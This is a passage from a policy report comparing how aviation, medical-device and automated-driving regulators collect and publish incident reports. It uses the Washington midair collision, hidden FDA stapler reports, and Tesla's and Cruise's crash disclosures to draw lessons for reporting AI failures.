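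National authorities may not put reporters' personal details in their databases. Subject to national criminal law, governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learn of only from a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. The protections against proceedings and punishment do not cover willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

In the decision rule, the regulation raises the penalty for silence, *S*, and lowers the penalty for reporting, *F*. The US waiver mainly lowers *F*. A duty to report still depends on someone being able to discover when a person hasn't reported, and the public sees little of what is reported. Governments publish anonymous totals in annual safety reviews, while manufacturers, airlines and other listed parties can request more. The EU's later law on AI also requires incident reports, but from companies.

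### Public accident investigation

Accident investigators publish far more than either ASRS or ASIAS. The NTSB names the companies and aircraft involved, holds public hearings, and releases its evidence and finding of probable cause. Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, attributes much of the improvement in aviation safety after 1960 to public analysis of root causes followed by compulsory rules. In 1960, two airliners collided over Brooklyn in circumstances much like those of a collision four years earlier.

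A full investigation is slow and expensive, so it usually follows a serious accident. ASRS collects thousands of near-miss reports, each with much less detail, and the two methods are meant to complement each other. A collision near Washington in January 2025 was a test of whether near-miss reports would lead anyone to act before an accident.

### Close encounters before the Washington collision

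On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's 200-foot altitude limit would have passed about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent path. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

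The NTSB searched the existing records for warnings. The table lists events near the airport, and some appear in more than one set of records.

| Records | Period | Events found | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports of airplane–helicopter close calls | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| FAA database of near midair collisions, all aircraft | 1987–2021 | 30 | Public |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | 2020–2024 | 85 | Airlines, ASIAS |
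| Controllers' voluntary reports of airplane–helicopter close calls | 2011–2023 | 26 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of airplane–helicopter close calls | 2013–2024 | 90 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: airplane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Routes 1 or 4 | 2018–2025 | 348 | FAA |

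The 15,214 encounters average 390 a month. Many were probably routine, because controllers often let pilots keep their distance by sight. In 85 of them, or about 26 a year, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The public ASRS database held fewer than one relevant report a year. The definitions differ and NASA publishes only a fraction of the reports it receives, but the gap shows that voluntary reports can badly understate how often a hazard occurs.

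### Why nobody acted

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs most US air traffic control, had access to most of these records. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and its staff classified none of them as near midair collisions. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that these reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers did not normally check the voluntary reports about the same events.

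The FAA and ASIAS also compared collision risk across airports, but they combined all the traffic at each airport, and Washington did not stand out. Airliners there received 13.9 automatic warnings to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The equipment suppresses those warnings below 900 feet, so this measure missed conflicts close to the runway.

The aircraft's operators knew less than the FAA. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or monitor its helicopters' recorded flight data. A later analysis of radar data found that 49% of helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, reviewed its pilots' reports but had no access to the radar counts. Civilian helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off warnings in airliners,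 and one changed its procedures when it found out.

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for movement on the ground. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why their proposals to move the route had failed.

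Some staff also feared speaking up. Controllers said they were comfortable filing protected voluntary reports, but a former quality control specialist told the NTSB that the tower's managers had discouraged compulsory reports because they made the tower "look bad." The specialist also described retaliation for raising concerns. If that account is right, staff were less candid when the law required them to report than when they were promised protection.

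### Publishing the data and analyzing it

The FAA already had the radar records, the controllers' reports and the proposals to move the route, so it could have found the danger without more publicity. It failed to analyze the data properly or act on the warnings it received. The Army and the civilian helicopter operators needed information from others, but a private notice after each close encounter would have been enough to alert them.

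The FAA also failed to publish safety data, and the need to keep pilots candid does little to excuse this. In 2021 it stopped adding to its public database of near midair collisions because of a software change. It did not routinely count close encounters in its radar data, let alone publish the totals. Publishing these counts would not have made pilots less candid, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not the pilot admits a mistake.

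It is uncertain whether publication would have prevented the collision. The public ASRS accounts already described helicopters above their altitude limits, conflicts near runway 33, and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes, as happened on the night of the collision. But about one account a year can look like isolated mistakes. A map of thousands of encounters clustered along one route would have been harder to dismiss, and airlines, journalists or members of Congress might have asked the FAA about it.

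Any such map would need an agreed definition of a close encounter, which the FAA did not have. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reported that the first estimates investigators received conflicted with later ones.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In its letters of February 17, NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and their locations, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the FAA to involve outside parties in sharing safety data at every air traffic facility. It asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out what stops its pilots from reporting. None of the recommendations to the FAA would open pilots' confidential reports to the public.

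The FAA does not have to accept this advice. In 2016 the NTSB asked it to teach controllers about two fatal midair collisions from the previous year. The FAA declined to use them as examples and said it had trained controllers in "threat and error management" instead. After the Washington collision, none of the airport's controllers whom investigators interviewed knew the term. The FAA acted faster on Route 4 and removed the dangerous section from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

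### What carries over to AI

ASRS takes reports from individuals, and the FAA can waive the penalty that many of them fear most. A company that reports a faulty AI model also has to worry about customers, investors and lawsuits, and waiving the regulator's penalties would not remove those risks. The aviation system therefore suits a company's engineers better than the company itself. But if only three people knew about a fault, removing the engineer's name from the report would not hide their identity from the employer.

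Pilots also know that others may have seen their mistakes. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's essay, points out that controllers can see much of what happens without a report, while a body that depends on AI companies to volunteer evidence cannot. A promise to waive penalties gives companies less reason to report failures that are unlikely to be discovered. NASA's independence would be easier to copy, although Accascina notes that SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing AI failures, gives no public body a role like NASA's.

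Removing names hides one of 45 airlines better than it hides one of a few leading AI developers. If only five companies train a certain kind of model, deleting the name leaves five candidates, and a single technical detail may identify the right one. De-identification should work better for the many businesses that use those models. An ASRS account can omit the airline but still name the airport and runway, so that other pilots know where the hazard is. An account of the faulty credit model could omit the bank but name the vendor's product. This would identify the vendor, so it would work best if the banks filed the reports.

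Lessons also spread easily in aviation because pilots use the same airports, equipment and procedures. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 had been flying the same approach as TWA 514, so their warning would have applied to that flight. AI models differ from one another and change often, so a fault in one version may be absent from the next. A warning about an AI fault will be most useful to firms that use the same model, like the two banks in the credit card case, or that follow the practice that caused it, such as treating a blank field as an answer.

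## Medical devices: summary reports that hid individual failures

Unlike NASA, which removes the airline's name from the reports it publishes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) names the manufacturer and the product in its public database of medical device failures. It leaves out who reported the failure and the hospital where it happened. But for two decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers report injuries and malfunctions in spreadsheets that the public could not see.

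### What the public database shows

The database is called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. But more than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

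The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. A MAUDE record can include the brand, model and lot number, codes for the type of fault, and a written account of what happened. The FDA deletes trade secrets and personal details. It warns that nobody can calculate failure rates from the database, because many failures go unreported and the records do not show how often people use each device.

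Manufacturers still file ordinary MAUDE reports even though the public is certain to learn their names (*d* = 1 in the decision rule). The database gained about 1.05 million device records for 2018 and 2.89 million for 2025. This is evidence against the strongest form of the candor argument, but the law requires these reports, and a rising total doesn't show how many failures companies leave out. Companies also report late. Only 71% of the 4.4 million reports in a 2025 study in the BMJ, a medical journal, were confirmed as on time, MedTech Dive reported. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

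### Why the FDA accepted spreadsheets

The alternative summary reporting program began in 1997. Manufacturers could request an exemption that let them send the FDA a summary, usually every quarter, instead of individual reports about well-known problems with a particular device. In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren, the head of the agency's device center, counted 108 exemptions over the life of the program. The exemptions did not cover deaths, except certain sudden deaths among people with older heart valve implants.

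Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the program, explained its purpose in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. After scandals over unreported failures, device companies faced criminal penalties, and thousands of reports began arriving each month. About 15 people had to review them, and many were so alike that Kessler called the work "mind-numbing." With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly check for new problems or a sudden rise in familiar ones.

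Summary reporting probably did save reviewers time. Manufacturers sent about 481,000 summary reports in 2017. Spending five minutes on each would take 40,000 hours, a year's work for about 20 full-time staff.

This explains why the FDA wanted spreadsheets but not why it kept them from the public. Each row covered one event and gave the manufacturer, brand, model, type of event and a code for the fault, but no written account. The FDA says the format was incompatible with MAUDE, but it could have posted the spreadsheets separately, as it eventually did. Anyone who knew about them could file a FOIA request, but an answer could take up to two years.

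### The surgical staplers

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major blood vessel. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the reports and might have concluded that staplers rarely failed, a mistake that an empty database would not have caused because nobody would have relied on it.

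The FDA had reserved the program for "well-known" events, but these events were not widely known outside the agency. Many surgeons had seen a stapler fail but did not know how often it happened elsewhere. Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the program.

Secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, which owns a leading stapler maker, used the exemption until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not. A hospital comparing the two companies in MAUDE would have seen a partial record for Medtronic and a fuller one for Ethicon. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports. Medtronic's public reports about staples, which it counts separately from staplers, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended.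 A reader who did not know about the exemption might have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

### What journalists found and the FDA released

In late 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) revealed that breast implant makers had used summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries. Later FDA disclosures raised the number above 350,000, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. In March 2019 KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. According to its *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*, safety researchers asked for the data, but FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb had no immediate plans to release it.

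In May, the agency announced that it would end the program and publish the past reports (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). In June, it revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released more than six million records dating back to 1999. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents after removing duplicates.

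| Device | Hidden incidents |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

The totals partly support the FDA's case for summaries. Millions of people use glucose meters several times a day, and a reviewer would learn little from another report of a meter losing power. But the number of incidents in a category was a poor guide to how much the public needed to know about it. Staplers made up only about 1% of the incidents, yet a warning about them would have been useful to surgeons.

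The hidden database also contained 176 deaths. About two-thirds fell under the heart valve exception, but the other 59 did not belong in the database. KFF Health News found that manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight of those 59 entries. Outsiders could not point out such errors while the database was secret.

Soon after the March 2019 story, the FDA began reviewing stapler safety, and in 2021 it moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight. It had held the stapler reports for years, so publicity probably did more than new evidence to prompt the review. The FAA also failed to act on its own records before the Washington collision.

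### Summary reporting after 2019

The FDA had already started a replacement that lets manufacturers summarize malfunctions every quarter, but not deaths or serious injuries. In 2019, about 87% of device types were eligible. The summaries appear publicly in MAUDE, but a summary of 156 events is a single record with the number in a note, so anyone who counts records without reading the notes will badly underestimate the failures.

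Other exemptions had the same effect on a larger scale. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, could file one "injury" report for up to 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits and send the details only to the FDA, in a spreadsheet. Manufacturers also reported some heart valve deaths to the agency in bulk, because they had learned of them from medical registries and wanted to avoid duplicate reports.

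A BMJ study described in Kenner (2026), *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that summary reporting through unpublished exemptions continued after 2019. In 57% of the summary reports it examined, the manufacturer used a code meaning that it had found no problem with the device or its use. In 38%, the manufacturer chose "insufficient information" to describe the device problem. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count. Publishing a summary report does little good if it omits the cause and number of events.

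### Searching for AI failures

The FDA had authorized 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of them had been studied for outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Reports of failures after these devices reach patients are more important because there is so little evidence from before.

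*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports, and a glucose meter with a smartphone app accounted for 275. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. However, in its breakdown by product code, the four largest codes account for only 82% of reports. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure, but the contrast with devices without AI is less certain.

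A device with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. The makers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, and some of the glucose meter reports described users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. Conversely, a system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many records lacked the basic facts needed to investigate. All 943 reports omitted the type of place where the event happened. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43%. The database listed two deaths, but the written accounts did not indicate that the device had caused either.

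In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024 and found MAUDE reports for only 52. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 29 of those had no matching report, so someone relying on MAUDE would have had no warning about two-thirds of the recalled devices. Some recalls may have come before anyone was harmed, and the researchers matched records by device and company name, which can miss some reports.

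About 61% of the 903 devices were eligible for summary malfunction reports. The eligible devices had a higher recall rate (6.7% compared with 1.7%), but this does not show that summaries let faults persist. Ren and colleagues suggest that the ineligible devices had to meet stricter evidence requirements.

### Faults that no single report can show

MAUDE's forms date from a time when most medical devices were hardware. FDA counts for April to August 2026 show 172,790 uses of the code for a dental implant that failed to bond with bone, 11,850 of "Computer Software Problem", and 15,295 of a code meaning that no suitable term was available. Manufacturers and others can use the form to record that a device gave a wrong reading, but not that a model has become less accurate for a certain group of patients.

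Babic and colleagues identify three AI problems that the reporting system misses. Let *x* be the information a model receives about a patient, and *y* whether the patient has the disease.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(*x*), the mix of patients. A model developed on obese younger men may work poorly for older men who are not obese.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of disease among patients who look the same to the model. This can happen when a hospital uses a model in a region where the same symptoms have different causes.
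- **Algorithmic instability** means that very similar patients get very different results. A stable model *f* satisfies |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K × distance(x₁, x₂), where K is a fixed limit. A skin cancer model that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could break this limit for two patients who differ only in how pale they are.

A doctor usually cannot detect any of these problems from a single patient. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but no report about an individual patient would show this.

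To see what a useful summary would need, suppose a model checks scans for a disease at the hospitals where its maker tested it and at one new hospital with different patients.

| | Original hospitals | New hospital | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Share of cases missed | 10% | 30% | 12% |

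Fifteen separate reports from the new hospital would look like ordinary misses, if anyone filed them at all. The combined figure of 12% would not alarm anyone either. The fault becomes visible only when someone divides each site's misses by its number of sick patients and reports the sites separately.

Aggregation therefore affects staplers and AI models differently. A surgeon could have learned from one good account of a stapler that locked up, but the summaries left out such accounts. A decline in an AI model's accuracy appears only in totals, but those totals must still show the number of patients, the site or patient group, and the version of the model. The same applies to the aggregated annual report that California's frontier AI law requires.

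Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to a model's training data and conditions of use. They would also compare results for similar patients and for different demographic groups. These reports could reveal problems before a patient dies, although a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's patients have changed unless the hospital shares its data.

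The FDA has so far concentrated on faster publication. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it planned to extend to medical devices by the end of May, replacing MAUDE and publishing reports in real time. In mid-July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly. Real-time publication would have helped surgeons learn about stapler failures sooner, but the FDA's announcement does not mention any new fields for AI.

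A form designed around individual complaints would have the same problem with the faulty credit model. A regulator could publish all 3,000 refusals, each with the reason "insufficient employment history," and every one would look routine. If the form also recorded the software version, readers could see that refusals had risen after the update.

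## Automated driving: named crash reports with redacted details

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, publishes crash reports on automated driving every month and names the company in each one. It has required the reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of what happened, and Tesla has done so for nearly all of its driver-assistance crashes. By contrast, NASA's aviation reports leave out the airline's name but include the account of what happened.

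### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a person must supervise it constantly. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is also Level 2 in customer-owned cars.

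NHTSA requires 106 named manufacturers and operators, not drivers, to report crashes. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the crash meets one of the conditions below. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
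|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or news story, even if it has not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Withholding one report for a year could cost about $10.2 million.

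The original order gave companies a day to report serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The current version, which took effect in June 2025, extended this to five days. It also added the $1,000 threshold, ended most duplicate reporting, and no longer requires a report of a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

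In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation (NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026)). Without a regulation or an extension, the duty to report ends in April 2028. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies, so the file has no equivalent of the close-call reports that pilots send to NASA.

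### What the public file contains

Each published crash report names the company and gives the vehicle's make, model and year, the city, the month, the road conditions, the speed before the crash, what the vehicle hit and how badly anyone was hurt. NHTSA removes personal information, the day of the month and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. It publishes the rest as the company submitted it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

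A company can claim that three fields contain confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the vehicle was within its "operational design domain," the conditions in which the system is meant to work
- the narrative, a written account of the crash

NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the words in the narrative that qualify as confidential. Once a company files a proper request for confidentiality, NHTSA withholds the bracketed text until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

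### What readers learn from Waymo and Tesla

Waymo publishes its crash narratives. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Waymo explained this in its report. If Waymo had redacted the narrative, the entry would have shown a fatal crash involving a Waymo under automated control, and many readers would have blamed the robotaxi. Readers still have to trust Waymo's account, because NHTSA does not require anyone to verify a report independently.

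Tesla's report on a fatal crash near Pattonsburg, Missouri, is much less informative. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the report to the crash, in which a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 and hit a guardrail. State troopers had said only that the driver "veered off" the road. Tesla's report added that driver assistance was engaged and the car was traveling at 73 miles per hour.

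Readers cannot learn which software the car was running, whether Tesla had designed it for that road, whether it was on when the car left the road, or whether the software or the driver steered toward the guardrail. Tesla had to report the crash if the system had been on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. A car travelling at 73 miles per hour covers about 0.6 miles in that time, so the driver could have switched the system off well before the crash.

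Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* identifies crashes in Tesla's redacted entries by comparing the city, vehicle, time of day and outcome with local news reports. By mid-October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. Bereaved families can therefore find out that the system was engaged, but the redactions still hide what it did.

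According to Electrek, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

### Seventeen robotaxi crashes, before and after

Tesla also redacted every crash narrative for its robotaxis, which it began testing in Austin, Texas, in 2025. It released all 17 narratives in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarizes each crash, and the crashes fall into four groups.

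| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The automated system hit a fixed object, trailer hitch or parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator took control and hit a fixed object | 2 |
| Other: a dog, a reversing car, a punctured tire | 3 |

A careful reader could have guessed at some of the first group from the unredacted fields, which showed a speed of zero. But those fields did not show that a remote operator was driving in two of the crashes. In one, the automated system had stopped and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The operator then drove over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. Now that Tesla no longer withholds this account, other companies that use remote operators can check their procedures against it.

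The release also helped Tesla, because it showed that other people had caused many of the crashes. Electrek, which had often criticized the redactions, called them a "self-inflicted wound."

Tesla has continued to publish at least some robotaxi narratives. One from Dallas in September 2026 describes a car driving over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Tesla's driver-assistance narratives were still redacted that autumn.

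### Tesla's reasons and the Washington Post's lawsuit

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA under FOIA for the redacted details. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla asked the judge to keep them secret, arguing that competitors could use them to assess how well each version of its technology worked and determine how many crashes involved it. The Drive reported Tesla's claim that this could cause "financial and economic harm."

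The argument has some force for the software version, because anyone with thousands of reports sorted by version could estimate whether Tesla's updates were working. It is weaker for the narratives, because a competitor learns little about Tesla's engineering from reading that a car hit a guardrail. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions in crash narratives might go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News.

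In March 2026 the judge ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions from the newspaper under the FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information, but that it had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information or information on whether Tesla's cars were within their operational design domain. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, which gave the company reason to expect secrecy. Closer review of new confidentiality requests would weaken that argument in future cases.

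The judge also considered whether disclosure would discourage companies from giving the government similar information. This candor argument does not fit well here because companies must report these crashes whether or not they expect publicity. Publication could still make the narratives vaguer, and follow-up inquiries may depend more on secrecy than the required reports do. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), sent the same month, asked NHTSA to protect material the company had supplied about eight reported crashes.

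### What Cruise left out

The best-known failure to report candidly under the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators, but did not mention it. They relied on the full video to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and showed journalists footage that ended before the dragging began.

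California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video only on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video at their first meeting. A later review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that Cruise had tried to show it but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging.

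| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended the driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and extra reporting duties, September 2024 |
| US Justice Department | $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement over a false report, November 2024 |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. The suspension did far more damage to Cruise. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

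Under the decision rule for reporting, Cruise should have told regulators everything. Discovery was very likely because there was a video, the victim had survived, and emergency workers had found her under the car. The penalty for concealment was also enormous. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and found that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first impact. Staff under that kind of pressure may not weigh the consequences at all.

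Fear of publicity seems to have affected what Cruise told officials, which gives the candor argument some support. But secrecy alone would probably not have solved the problem, because the DMV could suspend the company's permits whether or not the public knew. Sanctions eventually punished the omission and may have made other companies more careful. They worked because the missing evidence existed and several agencies could compare what Cruise had told them. A similar threat would deter a bank less, because a faulty credit model leaves no victim as obvious as an injured pedestrian.

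### Why the counts mislead

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, even though the amended order covers fewer crashes than before. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. Judging how dangerous the vehicles are would also require the distance they drove. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), opened for a separate complaint about speeding near schools, estimates that there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, but fleet size can't substitute for distance because some may drive all day and others hardly at all.

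Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Some cars automatically send data to the manufacturer after a crash. Other manufacturers may hear nothing unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. The number of reports is therefore

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes detected

The following numbers are invented.

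| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 20 million |
| Actual crashes | 40 | 20 |
| Share detected | 100% | 30% |
| Reports | 40 | 6 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Maker A files nearly seven times as many reports as Maker B and still looks slightly worse after an adjustment for mileage, even though Maker B's cars crash two and a half times as often. Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, according to Electrek, which believes that Tesla owners also drive the most miles with such systems. Better crash detection may explain some of Tesla's share that mileage doesn't.

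Crash rates also depend on the kind of road. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, compares the company's crashes with its published mileage and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. It also notes that the share of Full Self-Driving miles away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City streets are harder to drive on, so the crash rate could rise even if the software had not become worse.

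Several commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to produce "scorecards" comparing companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for an investigator, but readers of the monthly file see every company's name beside its crashes and cannot request the mileage.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes better comparisons possible. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) combined this mileage with the crash reports Waymo filed under the order. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where Waymo drives and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It used outcomes such as injuries and air bag deployments, which companies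 and police record more consistently than minor scrapes.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (with a statistical uncertainty range of 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crashes against the public file. The study could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death, more than Waymo's cars had covered.

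### What publication has done to reporting

Publishing names has not stopped companies from reporting. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year, including 3,704 about driver assistance, and says the driver-assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. Before the order, it received few timely notices, and manufacturers sent them inconsistently. However, the law requires companies to file these reports, as it does for medical devices.

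Companies also do not always comply fully. In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection. NHTSA looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and consumer complaints, which works because serious crashes leave evidence outside the company.

The file reaches the public fairly quickly, since Lambert counted July's crashes in mid-September. Nobody appears to have compared these narratives with what the same companies would have written if promised secrecy, so the effect of publication on their candor remains unknown. Tesla's redactions show that a company can meet a duty to report by name and still withhold the details other developers could learn from.

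## The EU AI Act: reports to authorities, little duty to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious AI failures to public authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. An EU authority can withhold the company's name, the account of the failure and even the number of reports it receives. NHTSA's monthly file, by contrast, names the company involved in every crash.

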